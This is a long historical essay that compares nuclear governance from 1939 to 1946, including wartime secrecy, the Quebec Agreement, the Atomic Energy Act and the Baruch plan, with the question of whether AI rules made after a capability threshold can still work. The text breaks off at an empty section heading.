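# Nuclear governance after 1945 as a test case for regulating AI after a capability threshold

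## What the argument says, and the dates behind it

Nuclear governance is the body of statutes, treaties and inspection agreements that governments use to control nuclear weapons, the materials that go into them, and the power reactors that use and make some of the same materials. Governments created almost all of it after the United States exploded the first nuclear device in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Congress passed its first law on atomic energy a year later, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have promised not to build nuclear weapons, took effect in 1970.

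People who study how to govern artificial intelligence often return to this history. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to it for lessons, on matters as far apart as secrecy among physicists and liability for reactor accidents. One lesson that people draw concerns timing. In steps, it goes like this:

1. Nuclear weapons crossed a clear capability threshold in July 1945.
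2. Most of the binding rules on nuclear technology came later, many of them more than a decade later.
3. Some of those rules worked.
4. So governments may still be able to make rules on AI after transformative AI appears, and those rules may still matter.

A capability threshold is the point at which a technology can first do what makes it dangerous or decisive. For nuclear weapons, that was the test of 16 July 1945. A binding rule is a statute, licence condition, treaty or inspection agreement with legal force, unlike a plan, pledge or norm. The lag is the time between a capability threshold and the day a binding rule on that capability enters into force. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy, security or the pace of research on at least the scale of an industrial revolution. Compute means the chips and data centers that developers use to train and run AI models. Model weights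 are the numbers that make up a trained model, stored in a file that anyone who has it can copy.

Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy, has come closest to making this argument in print. Writing in Asterisk, he advises people who worry about AI not to despair if the first rules look weak, since the nuclear rules also began weak and took three decades to strengthen. He doesn't say when the three decades begin. They could run from 1945 to about India's first test in 1974, or from 1968 to the inspection reforms of 1997. U.S. lawmakers expected something similar, writing in the opening section of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* that any legislation would "necessarily be subject to revision from time to time".

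Robichaud adds the condition that there be enough warning signs along the way, and the argument depends heavily on it. His examples are India's test and the 1991 discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq. Both were alarming, and the world had time to respond to both.

Karryl Kim Sagun-Trajano, a researcher in Singapore, sees the late start of nuclear regulation as a reason to regulate AI early rather than as reassurance. In RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023), she notes that the physicist Alvin Weinberg called for nuclear regulation before a Senate committee in December 1945, four months after Hiroshima. She excuses the delay because wartime secrecy kept the subject out of public debate, but she thinks AI regulators have no such excuse and need not take decades to start.

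Step 3 is the vaguest of the four. If "worked" means that fewer states have the bomb than people feared, the claim is defensible, since President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s, and nine have one today. If it means that the rules kept arsenals small, they failed. By Robichaud's figures, the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended. The first sense is enough for the argument, which needs only "some". The move from step 3 to step 4 is also an inference from a single case, which can show that late rules don't always fail but not how often they do. Hatz notes this weakness in the historical literature generally.

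### The opposite reading

The same dates fit a gloomier conclusion, that people who make rules late have to accept whatever has already happened. The best evidence is one sentence of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, published the official text as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1970). It defines a "nuclear-weapon State" as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Governments signed the treaty in July 1968, eighteen months after that cut-off. CVCE's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1 July 1968)* (1968) lists the five states that qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. China first tested in October 1964, so a cut-off three years earlier would have excluded it and left four.

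The treaty's other terms divide states the same way. States without the bomb agree never to make or acquire one, while states with it agree not to pass it on and to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament, with no deadline. Any amendment needs the vote of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty, so the five that had crossed the threshold in time also got a veto over later changes.

Nuclear testing followed a similar pattern. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but the nuclear-weapon states continued testing underground, as the physicians' group IPPNW recalls in *30 years later* (2026). A treaty banning all tests opened for signature in 1996 but still has no legal force. The United States, Russia and China are among the states whose ratification is missing, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty at divisive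 time* (Lederer, 2026).

Late rules and decisions can sometimes reverse what has already happened. In the 1946 act, Congress took ownership of all fissile material in the country, including any that private parties already held, and compensated them. South Africa built six warheads and later gave them up. But the late treaties generally put real obligations on states that had not yet built a bomb and fairly few on states that had. This pattern makes the two readings less opposed than they look. People who mainly fear proliferation, the spread of the weapons to more states, can take comfort from it, but it offers little to people who mainly fear the first few holders.

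### Why fissile material is the hard part

Most of the rules are about materials because of the physics of fission. When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom, the nucleus usually splits into two lighter ones, a process called fission. This releases energy and two or three new neutrons, which can split other nuclei and start a chain reaction. If each fission causes *k* more on average, then after *n* rounds each original fission has led to *k*ⁿ new ones. A reactor keeps *k* at 1, so the reaction holds steady. In a bomb, *k* is near 2, so the number of fissions roughly doubles each round. About eighty doublings are enough to split every atom in a kilogram of uranium-235, and at roughly a hundred-millionth of a second per round, they take less than a millionth of a second.

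Governments could not keep the knowledge of how to build a nuclear bomb secret for long, but the material is much harder to get. Only about seven in every thousand atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235. Nearly all the rest are uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. The two are chemically the same and differ in mass by only about one per cent, so an enrichment plant has to exploit that difference many times. The IAEA sets its "significant quantity", the amount from which a bomb might be made, at 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Even a plant that wasted nothing would need about three and a half tonnes of natural uranium to produce that much.

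Reactors offer another route to weapons material. Most of the uranium in ordinary reactor fuel is uranium-238, and some of its nuclei absorb a neutron without splitting. Within days, most of those nuclei turn into plutonium-239, which can sustain a chain reaction much as uranium-235 does. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can separate it from the used fuel without an enrichment plant, though the fuel is so radioactive that they must work behind heavy shielding. The significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kg. A power station that runs on uranium makes plutonium even if its owner doesn't want it, which is why rules about electricity and rules about weapons keep overlapping.

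Fissile material is plutonium or uranium enriched in the isotope 235, either of which can sustain the chain reaction a bomb needs. Robichaud thinks the nearest equivalent for AI is compute. But, as several writers have noticed, nothing in the nuclear case corresponds to a finished set of model weights that anyone can copy.

### The rules and their lags

Three of the nine rules at the core of the record are American statutes. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a government commission control over the production of fissile material. The 1954 act allowed private industry to enter the field, as Eisenhower explained in *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1954). The Price-Anderson Act, *Public Law 85-256* (U.S. Congress, 1957), capped the new industry's liability for an accident.

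The other six are international. The IAEA's *Statute* is its founding treaty. *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961) set out the IAEA's first procedures for safeguards, the accounting and inspections it uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The Partial Test Ban, reproduced in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, moved testing underground. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came next, followed by the still unratified Comprehensive Test Ban and the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it.

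| Rule | Date | Years after July 1945 | Nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act of 1946 | Signed 1 August 1946 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | Signed 30 August 1954 | 9.1 | 3 |
| IAEA Statute | In force 29 July 1957 | 12.0 | 3 |
| Price-Anderson Act | Signed 2 September 1957 | 12.1 | 3 |
| First safeguards document | Approved 31 January 1961 | 15.5 | 4 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | In force 10 October 1963 | 18.2 | 4 |
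| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Signed 1 July 1968; in force 5 March 1970 | 23.0; 24.6 | 6 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Opened for signature 24 September 1996; not in force | 51.2 to signature | 7 |
| Additional Protocol | Model text approved 15 May 1997 | 51.8 | 7 |

The last column counts each state from its first nuclear test: the United States in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960, China in 1964 and India in 1974. Israel has never announced a test, so it is counted from 1967, when, by Robichaud's account, it secretly built a bomb. This is why the row for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear states, shows six. Pakistan first tested in May 1998 but could probably have assembled a weapon some years earlier, and counting it from that earlier point would raise the last two rows to eight. South Africa built and dismantled its warheads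 between 1970 and 1996, so they don't appear in any row. Pakistan and North Korea, which first tested in 2006, bring the total to today's nine.

Some of these figures are not strictly lags. Under paragraph 23 of the 1961 document, its procedures bound a state only once that state had an agreement with the agency in force. The Additional Protocol is a model for agreements with individual states. Disarmament Diplomacy's *New IAEA Safeguards Protocol* (1997) reprints the announcement of its approval in May 1997, but the first state to have one in force was Australia, that December, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024). The lag is therefore 52.4 years for Australia and longer for the other 142 states on the list. The lag for the Comprehensive Test Ban cannot be calculated yet. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban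 Treaty* records that the American president signed it on the day it opened for signature, but it has still not taken effect, more than eighty-one years after the New Mexico test. The lag for the 1946 act is also slightly longer than the act's date suggests, because the new commission took over only on 1 January 1947, according to the Department of Energy's *August 1, 1946*.

The quickest rule on the list needed the consent of one legislature, and every rule that needed several governments took at least twelve years. Two of the slow entries, however, are American statutes about civilian reactors, so slow diplomacy doesn't explain the whole column. The bomb test is also a strange date to count from for those two, because the civilian reactor industry did not exist in 1945.

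The choice of starting point matters more for the 1946 act than for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938. Counted from then, the act came after 7.6 years instead of 1.0, and the treaty entered into force after 31.2 years instead of 24.6. The extra 6.6 years make the act slow rather than prompt. They lengthen the treaty's interval by about a quarter, but it was late by either count.

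For the reactor rules, a better starting date is 2 December 1942, when Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction. The 1954 act came 11.7 years later, the Price-Anderson Act 14.8 years later and the first safeguards document 18.2 years later. But Fermi's reactor produced almost no power, and in 1957 Congress was mainly concerned about a large accident at a power station. The Price-Anderson Act came twelve years after the bomb, but three months before the first full-scale American nuclear power station started up at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in December 1957.

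This somewhat weakens step 2. The treaties on weapons and testing were late from any sensible starting point, so they can serve as evidence about late rules. The American reactor statutes are much weaker evidence because it isn't clear that they were late, and anyone who cites their successes in support of the argument is probably citing rules that arrived in time.

The choice of starting date also affects which part of nuclear history resembles AI. Several works Hatz reviewed compare the present with the years from 1938 to 1945, when physicists could see that a bomb was possible in theory but nobody had built one.

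## 1939 to July 1945: attempts at control before the first bomb

People tried to control the bomb before it existed, so step 2 of the argument needs some qualification. Physicists kept results out of journals. Britain and the United States signed a secret agreement on when they could use the weapon, and they bought most of the uranium ore then on the market. Scientists and officials wrote plans for international control, the 1940s term for placing dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, and two lawyers drafted an American statute. A few of these efforts bound governments, but none was public, and none hindered the building of the first bomb.

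### Keeping fission out of the journals

The physicist Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before fission was discovered. He applied for a British patent on it in 1934 and later assigned the patent to the Admiralty, which kept it secret. Szilard has since become a standard example of someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and managed to reduce the danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, commissioned a case study from the researcher Katja Grace to check whether this story is true (*New report*, 2015). The patent is weak evidence for it. Patents usually make an invention more public, and Grace raised this puzzle with the historian in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*. Her study found it unclear whether Szilard wanted to hide the idea or to interest the military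 in it, and she judged that the patent achieved neither.

In early 1939, after physicists had learned that uranium nuclei split, groups in New York and Paris were measuring how many neutrons each fission releases, since a chain reaction depends on that number. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account that the US government released in August 1945, Leo Szilard and four colleagues, including Enrico Fermi, recruited the Danish physicist Niels Bohr that spring to help stop publication of further results by voluntary agreement. Leading American and British physicists agreed. Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris group, refused, apparently because an American journal had already printed a letter on the subject, submitted before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

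In April 1939 Joliot's group published an estimate of about 3.5 neutrons per fission. That was too high, but any competent physicist could see from it that a chain reaction was probably possible. Within days, physicists in Germany wrote to their government about explosives. Grace blames Joliot's publication for several countries' decisions to begin weapons research, which shows that a voluntary ban can do little once one good laboratory stays out. Journals kept printing fission research freely for about another year, although a few authors withheld papers.

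The second attempt went better. In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control publication in American journals, and the National Research Council, a body that advises the US government on science, set one up. Editors sent the committee any paper they were unsure about, and its members asked the author to wait if they thought the paper dangerous. Nobody had to comply, but Smyth reports that nearly everyone did. The system failed badly at least once, in June 1940, when the *Physical Review* published the discovery of neptunium, the element that uranium-238 turns into on its way to becoming plutonium. British physicists protested. The silence also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that the Americans had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb.

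The best argument that secrecy mattered concerns graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In 1940 Fermi and Szilard's group found that very pure graphite would work, and at Szilard's urging they didn't publish. German physicists also measured graphite but got a discouraging result, probably because their samples were impure, and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this set them back, since some German scientists suspected the impurities and the army may have rejected purer graphite as too expensive. According to MIRI's summary of Grace's findings, Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but it was so far behind for other reasons that this may not have changed anything.

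Szilard was also trying to get a bomb built. He helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt in the summer of 1939, and he wanted secrecy to keep Germany from building one first, not to restrain the United States.

### Secret agreements that did bind

On 19 August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill signed an agreement in Quebec on "Tube Alloys", the British code name for the bomb project. It contained the first rules on nuclear weapons to bind any government. According to the text in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement*, the two governments promised never to use the weapon against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or give third parties information about it without each other's consent. The agreement also let the American president decide what industrial benefit Britain could draw from the work after the war.

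Churchill wanted the agreement mainly because American officials had cut off the flow of information to British scientists the winter before. The agreement restored only part of that flow. A new Combined Policy Committee of American, British and Canadian members was to oversee the exchange. For the big production plants, the agreement promised only "ad hoc arrangements" subject to the committee's approval, according to the text that the State Department's Office of the Historian reprints. General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, used such vague wording to limit British scientists to the work where he needed them.

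This agreement was a binding rule by the definition used so far. The British treaty record, UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943), lists it as a bilateral treaty in force from the day it was signed, so its lag is minus 1.9 years. The two governments also kept to it. On 4 July 1945, twelve days before the New Mexico test, the British formally consented to the use of the bomb against Japan.

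The agreement is an exception to step 2, though an odd one. It was meant to finish the bomb sooner, and its consent clause protected one ally from the other's decisions more than it protected anyone else. Few people knew of the agreement. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, disliked the consent clause, and Congress would probably have refused to support it, but Congress didn't learn of the agreement until after the war. The British government published the text only in 1954. A spy in England gave Soviet military intelligence details within about two weeks. A promise that two leaders make in secret is also easy for their successors to drop. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended most of the technical sharing, and a replacement arrangement in January 1948 removed Britain's say over the bomb's use.

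Under the other binding arrangement, the two governments set up the Combined Development Trust in June 1944, with Groves as chairman, to buy rights to uranium and thorium around the world. Thorium is a metal that reactors can also turn into bomb material. One aim of the trust, according to the Nuclear Museum, an American history site, was to deny ore to the Soviet Union. To hide the spending from Congress, the Manhattan Project moved tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account.

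The richest known uranium deposit was in the Belgian Congo. In a memorandum published by the Office of the Historian, the Belgian government agreed in September 1944 that uranium and thorium ores everywhere should come under "effective control for the protection of civilization", and that the mining company would contract to sell to the Trust. In practice, "effective control" meant that Britain and the United States got the ore. Winant, the American ambassador in London, accepted on behalf of both buyers and stated that the exchange of letters would itself constitute an agreement (*The American Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Winant) to the Belgian Minister*).

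Buying up uranium ore could delay a determined state, but only while the buyers had found more of it than anyone else. In December 1945, Groves (1945) reported in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* that the Trust's group of nations controlled 97 per cent of uranium output from the countries then producing it. That figure covers only existing mines, and before the bomb almost nobody had looked hard for uranium. Groves also noted large lower-grade deposits in South Africa and Sweden. The Soviet Union found what it needed in eastern Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia, and tested a bomb in August 1949. A shortage of uranium probably delayed the Soviet project. Igor Kurchatov, who directed it, reportedly said that uranium captured in Germany had brought its first production reactor forward by about a year.

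### Why Bohr wanted to talk to Moscow first

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and began advising the bomb's designers at Los Alamos. He assumed they would succeed and worried instead about the arms race afterwards. He thought governments had a better chance of preventing it before the first bomb than after.

Bohr reasoned first that the project could not be kept secret. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, a US Energy Department history, records that he knew the Soviets had been aware of it since 1942 and expected them to spare no effort to catch up. He thought that if the United States and Britain told Stalin about the project, without handing over designs, while all three were allies and nobody had a weapon, they would give away little and might earn some trust. If they waited until they had a bomb, the same offer would look like a threat or an attempt to preserve their lead,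 and Stalin would have every reason to stall until he had a bomb of his own. Bohr also believed that any system of control would require countries to open their laboratories and factories to one another. That was a great deal to ask of the Soviet Union, and he thought an early approach was the best way to find out whether it would agree.

Churchill met Bohr in May 1944 and was impatient and unpersuaded. He thought the new weapon was just a bigger bomb that raised no new question of principle, and that Britain needed a shared monopoly with the Americans after the war. He also distrusted Bohr personally. A Soviet physicist had invited Bohr to Moscow by letter, which looked suspicious even though Bohr had shown the letter to British intelligence. Roosevelt gave Bohr a friendly hearing in August and seemed interested.

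Less than a month later the two leaders met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. *The Roosevelt-Churchill “Tube Alloys” Deal* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944) records that the suggestion of informing the world, with a view to an international agreement, "is not accepted". Roosevelt and Churchill ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities and agreed to keep collaborating after Japan's defeat. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, American officials had no authenticated copy of the signed document, and Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy.

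Soviet espionage is evidence both for and against the view that Bohr's approach would have worked. Stalin already knew about the project, so telling him would have given away much less than Churchill feared, and keeping quiet confirmed to him that his allies were hiding it. But Stalin had also started his own bomb project by early 1943, while his country was still fighting for survival, and he might well have accepted the information and carried on. The United States eventually approached Moscow on 24 July 1945, eight days after the test, when President Truman remarked to Stalin that it had a new weapon of unusual force. Truman didn't mention that the weapon was atomic or propose any control.

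### Plans from inside the project

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the two scientists who supervised American war research, reached much the same view as Bohr and had better access. Bush warned Stimson that an Anglo-American monopoly might drive the Soviets to extraordinary efforts and end in a catastrophic conflict, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. At Stimson's request, they sent him a fuller memorandum on 30 September 1944. It proposed that countries freely exchange all scientific information on the subject through an international organisation whose staff could enter any atomic laboratory, factory or military site in the world.

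According to Atomic Archive's history of the project, they expected the American and British lead to last three or four years at most and much bigger bombs to follow, so they argued that only agreements preventing secret research and surprise attack could provide security. They were nearly right about the lead, which lasted four years and six weeks from the New Mexico test to the first Soviet one, but their foresight didn't produce a decision. In March 1945 Stimson raised the choice between secrecy and international control with Roosevelt and urged him to settle it before anyone used the bomb. Roosevelt died four weeks later without deciding. The ideas about international control still shaped the Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations in 1946.

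Scientists lower in the hierarchy also made proposals. At the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where Fermi had run the first reactor, a committee led by the industrial scientist Zay Jeffries finished a report in November 1944. The report mostly covered the peacetime future of the field, but the committee also called for an international authority with police powers over the means of nuclear war. The report went to the laboratory's management and had no visible effect on policy.

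The Franck Report, completed at the same laboratory on 11 June 1945 by a committee under the physicist James Franck, is better known because it opposed a surprise attack on Japan. Its seven signatories, including Szilard, recommended demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place before representatives of the United Nations. They thought a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for any later agreement, and an arms race would begin as soon as the United States revealed the weapon. The report also suggested how control might work. Countries might ration uranium ore or, if they wanted to use nuclear power on a large scale, track exactly what became of every pound they mined. The second idea is close to what the IAEA's inspectors began to do about fifteen years later.

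The report reached Washington within days, but officials there had largely made up their minds. On 16 June four senior physicists on the project, including Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, advised that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. On 21 June the Interim Committee, the government's advisory group on the bomb, reaffirmed its recommendation to use the weapon without warning.

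### How far the draft law had gone

Stimson created the Interim Committee in May 1945 to advise on the bomb and on what should follow it, including legislation. Bush and Conant had sketched a law with a colleague in July 1944, and Conant gave the sketch to the committee on 9 July 1945. Two lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, then turned the idea into a bill.

The committee first reviewed its draft law on 19 July, three days after the test. According to Atomic Archive's *Notes of the Interim Committee Meeting* (1945), only four members attended, and the acting chairman suggested that they keep to general principles and leave the wording for later. The draft proposed a nine-member commission, with four seats for military officers. Bush and Conant wanted only civilians, while Royall thought Congress would act faster if the military were strongly represented. Conant worried about the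 commission's sweeping power over university research and asked for a measurable limit below which laboratories could work freely. Another member suggested defining the limit by the energy an experiment released. Bush thought the censorship provisions too broad. The committee sent the draft back to two army lieutenants to rewrite.

At the same meeting, Bush and Conant presented a tentative proposal for international control through the United Nations. With their agreement, the committee postponed it until after the Potsdam Conference, where Truman met Stalin and Churchill. As a result, what little discussion the United States had with the Soviet Union about the future of the bomb took place before its own advisers had considered what to propose.

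When the bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August, the domestic law was still a draft that nobody had introduced in Congress. According to Atomic Archive's history of the project, the draft reached Truman through the State Department shortly after the fighting stopped. Members of Congress introduced it as the May-Johnson bill on 3 October 1945, 58 days after Hiroshima. That is fast for a law creating a new branch of government, probably mainly because drafting had started early. But the planners had never had to persuade anyone outside their own circle. Many project scientists objected to the bill when they saw it, and Congress eventually passed a different one.

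Step 2 therefore holds for public statutes and for treaties between rivals, all of which came after the test, although plans and secret agreements came before it. Secrecy is a large part of the reason the statutes and treaties came later. Congress could not openly debate a weapon that most of its members had never heard of, and the Soviet Union could not negotiate over one that its allies refused to discuss. The agreements governments made before July 1945 were between partners who wanted the bomb, or between those partners and a supplier of ore.

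## 1945 to 1949: a national law passes and international control fails

In the summer of 1946, Congress passed the first public law on atomic energy while negotiators at the United Nations were failing to agree on an international one. The national law was much easier to agree on. The American government already owned the bombs, the factories and almost all the fissile material in the country, so Congress mainly had to decide who in Washington would run them. An international agreement required the United States to give up a weapon that no other country had, and the Soviet Union to open its territory to foreigners. Each government feared that the other would carry out only part of the agreement.

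### From the May-Johnson bill to the McMahon Act

The sponsors of the May-Johnson bill introduced it on 3 October 1945, and Truman urged Congress the same day to pass it quickly. The bill would have created a part-time commission with a full-time administrator and deputy, and military officers could have held both posts in some circumstances. Andrew May, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, allowed one day of hearings. According to Atomic Archive, Groves, Bush and Conant testified that the commission needed sweeping powers because only government control could prevent misuse.

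Fermi, Oppenheimer and the physicist Ernest Lawrence found the bill acceptable, but many less senior scientists in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, the uranium enrichment site in Tennessee, thought it would leave the army in charge and make ordinary scientific conversation a crime. They also complained that the commission could use its own security rules to hide its mistakes. The Chicago group recruited a law professor, Edward Levi. According to the Nuclear Museum, he objected that the bill amounted to a judgment on how research is best done.

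Szilard and others went to Washington to lobby, and the scientists founded a federation with a small office and one secretary. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large union federation backed the scientists. May conceded a second day of hearings, at which Szilard testified. Truman then withdrew his support for the bill, and a new Senate committee spent most of November and December learning nuclear physics, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, introduced a substitute bill on 20 December (the date is from the Y-12 National Security Complex, the weapons plant at Oak Ridge).

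McMahon's bill put civilians in charge of the whole atomic program, including the bombs. Groves objected to this and thought the bill was weak on security. In early 1946 the public learned that a spy ring in Canada had passed atomic information to Moscow, and senators became much more interested in secrecy. They added a committee through which the army and navy could appeal to the president, and changed McMahon's section on "dissemination of information" to one on "control of information". The Senate passed the bill on 1 June and the House on 20 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

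The final law gave the scientists the civilian commission they wanted, but it also imposed secrecy rules that carried the death penalty. Those rules make it hard to accept the National WWII Museum's claim that the scientists succeeded in relaxing the restrictions on sharing nuclear discoveries.

### What the Act did

In the Act, the U.S. Congress gave the new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of existing fissile material and of every plant that could produce more, except research facilities too small to make a bomb's worth "within a reasonable period of time". That threshold is roughly the measurable limit Conant had asked for in July 1945. The commission could lend fissile material to researchers and doctors, but never enough for any one of them to make a bomb. Americans could not produce fissile material abroad, and anyone who transferred mined uranium ore needed a licence.

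The president appointed the five commissioners with the Senate's consent. He also had to decide at least once a year how much fissile material the commission would produce, and to approve the making of bombs. Congress set no ceiling on either, which left the size of the arsenal to the president. It also set no rules on when he could use the weapons. The Act provided for civilian custody, but the armed forces have held nearly all American weapons from Eisenhower's presidency onward, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

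The secrecy provisions were unusual because they made information secret without a government decision to classify it. Congress defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power. Such data was secret from the moment someone thought of it or wrote it down, whether or not that person worked for the government, and it stayed secret until the commission decided that publishing it would do no harm. Anyone who passed it on with intent to injure the United States could be executed if a jury recommended it.

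Congress also forbade any exchange with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until it had declared, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards existed. This ended what remained of the wartime partnership with Britain, which Truman had already greatly weakened. In November 1945 he had agreed to "full and effective cooperation" with Britain and Canada. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study written for Congress, he told the British the following April that this covered only basic science. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb, though it might well have done so even if the partnership had continued.

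Congress did leave room for a treaty. Under section 8, any later international agreement that the Senate or Congress approved would override any conflicting parts of the Act. But the campaign for the Act hurt diplomacy. The scientists were also the main lobby for international control, and they spent much of the winter of 1945–46 fighting over the domestic bill instead. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of this period for people working on AI governance, argues that the domestic fight also divided the parties over international control. Wu suggests that the secrecy rules may have made other countries doubt that the United States would give up its monopoly.

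### Owning the dangerous plants

By the time Truman signed the Act, diplomats had set up a forum for negotiating international control. The United States, Britain and Canada proposed a United Nations commission on atomic energy in November 1945, and the Soviet Union agreed to it in Moscow in December after a trade. The Americans got a commission that would proceed by stages, completing each before beginning the next, and the Soviets got one that would answer to the Security Council, where they had a veto. The General Assembly created the commission in January 1946 without a dissenting vote and asked it for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons from national armaments. The later negotiations broke down largely over the stages and the veto.

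The State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, one of its senior officials, to prepare the American position. Acheson appointed a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. Oppenheimer was the board's leading scientist. The resulting Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946 was the most detailed American plan for international control.

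The consultants first rejected a simpler scheme, in which countries would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. Most of the steps towards a bomb are also steps towards a power station, so inspectors would often have to guess a plant owner's intentions. Tracking the material from the mine onward would also take a great many inspectors, who would need to know as much as the people they were checking. The consultants doubted that good scientists would want a job that was mostly policing. They also expected countries to keep suspecting one another as long as each was building plants it could use to make weapons.

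They proposed instead that an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, should own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run all the plants that could make bomb material. Countries could still do research and operate power stations under licence, with fuel from the Authority. Inspection would be far easier because merely having a national enrichment plant would be "a clear violation", as Williams (2005) puts it in *The Quick and the Dead*, and nobody would have to prove what the plant was for. A national mine would also be a violation, so other countries could catch one at the very start of the process of making bomb material.

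Nothing in the plan could stop a government from sending soldiers to seize the Authority's plants on its territory. The consultants accepted this and tried to make seizure not worth attempting. They wanted to spread the plants among countries so that no one would be far ahead if the system broke down. They also intended the Authority to hold no stockpile of bombs, so a country that seized a plant would still have to build its own. They thought it would need about a year to build enough weapons to matter, during which the others could go to war with conventional weapons. Lilienthal agreed that the plan was only a warning device, and argued that absolute security was unattainable.

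Two of the plan's technical assumptions were wrong. The consultants hoped the Authority could "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in an isotope that would make the fuel unusable in bombs and be very hard to remove. Groves and several scientists criticized this idea soon after publication, and it never worked as hoped. The plan also relied on rich uranium ore being rare. By the 1950s, prospectors had found so much that controlling the mines was no longer workable, according to Summerscales (2026) in *The Race to Nonproliferation*. The Authority would probably have lost its earliest warning within about ten years, though it would still have controlled the plants.

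### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. He first wanted to propose general disarmament, but Secretary of State James Byrnes ruled that out, and Baruch then concentrated on punishing violators. On 14 June 1946 he told the United Nations commission that violators must face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" and that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to prevent it. He also reduced what the Authority would own, leaving much of the mining and refining to private companies.

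The consultants had left punishment out of their plan because they considered it a political matter and assumed that a serious violation would probably mean war. Baruch thought a warning of three months to a year was too little without a guaranteed response. His critics, among them Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann, replied that abolishing the veto would not guarantee one. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could fight it without a Security Council vote, and a vote wouldn't make them fight if they were unwilling. The American government had insisted on a veto when it helped write the United Nations Charter in 1945, because it would not let other countries send American troops to war. Baruch's demand therefore gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to object and added little to anyone's security.

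Baruch also gets much of the blame for the order in which the plan would take effect, though the consultants had proposed stages before him. Zaidi and Dafoe count an early survey of Soviet resources among the central elements of Baruch's plan, but the consultants had already made a survey of raw materials their first step. Wu finds that Baruch's proposals on stages were no more detailed than the consultants'. The consultants hadn't wanted to write about stages, since a timetable implied distrust of the Soviet Union, but Bush, Conant and Groves, who sat on Acheson's committee, insisted. Bush pointed out that the United States was sending its soldiers home while the Soviet Union was keeping large armies, so giving up the bomb in one step would leave Moscow the stronger power.

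Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded on 19 June by proposing the opposite sequence. Countries would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy all they had within three months. Each government would punish violators under its own laws. A committee would meanwhile study how to check compliance, and the veto would stay. In later talks the Soviets accepted periodic inspections of plants that a country had declared, but not permanently stationed inspectors, and they offered almost nothing on finding secret plants.

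### Who goes first

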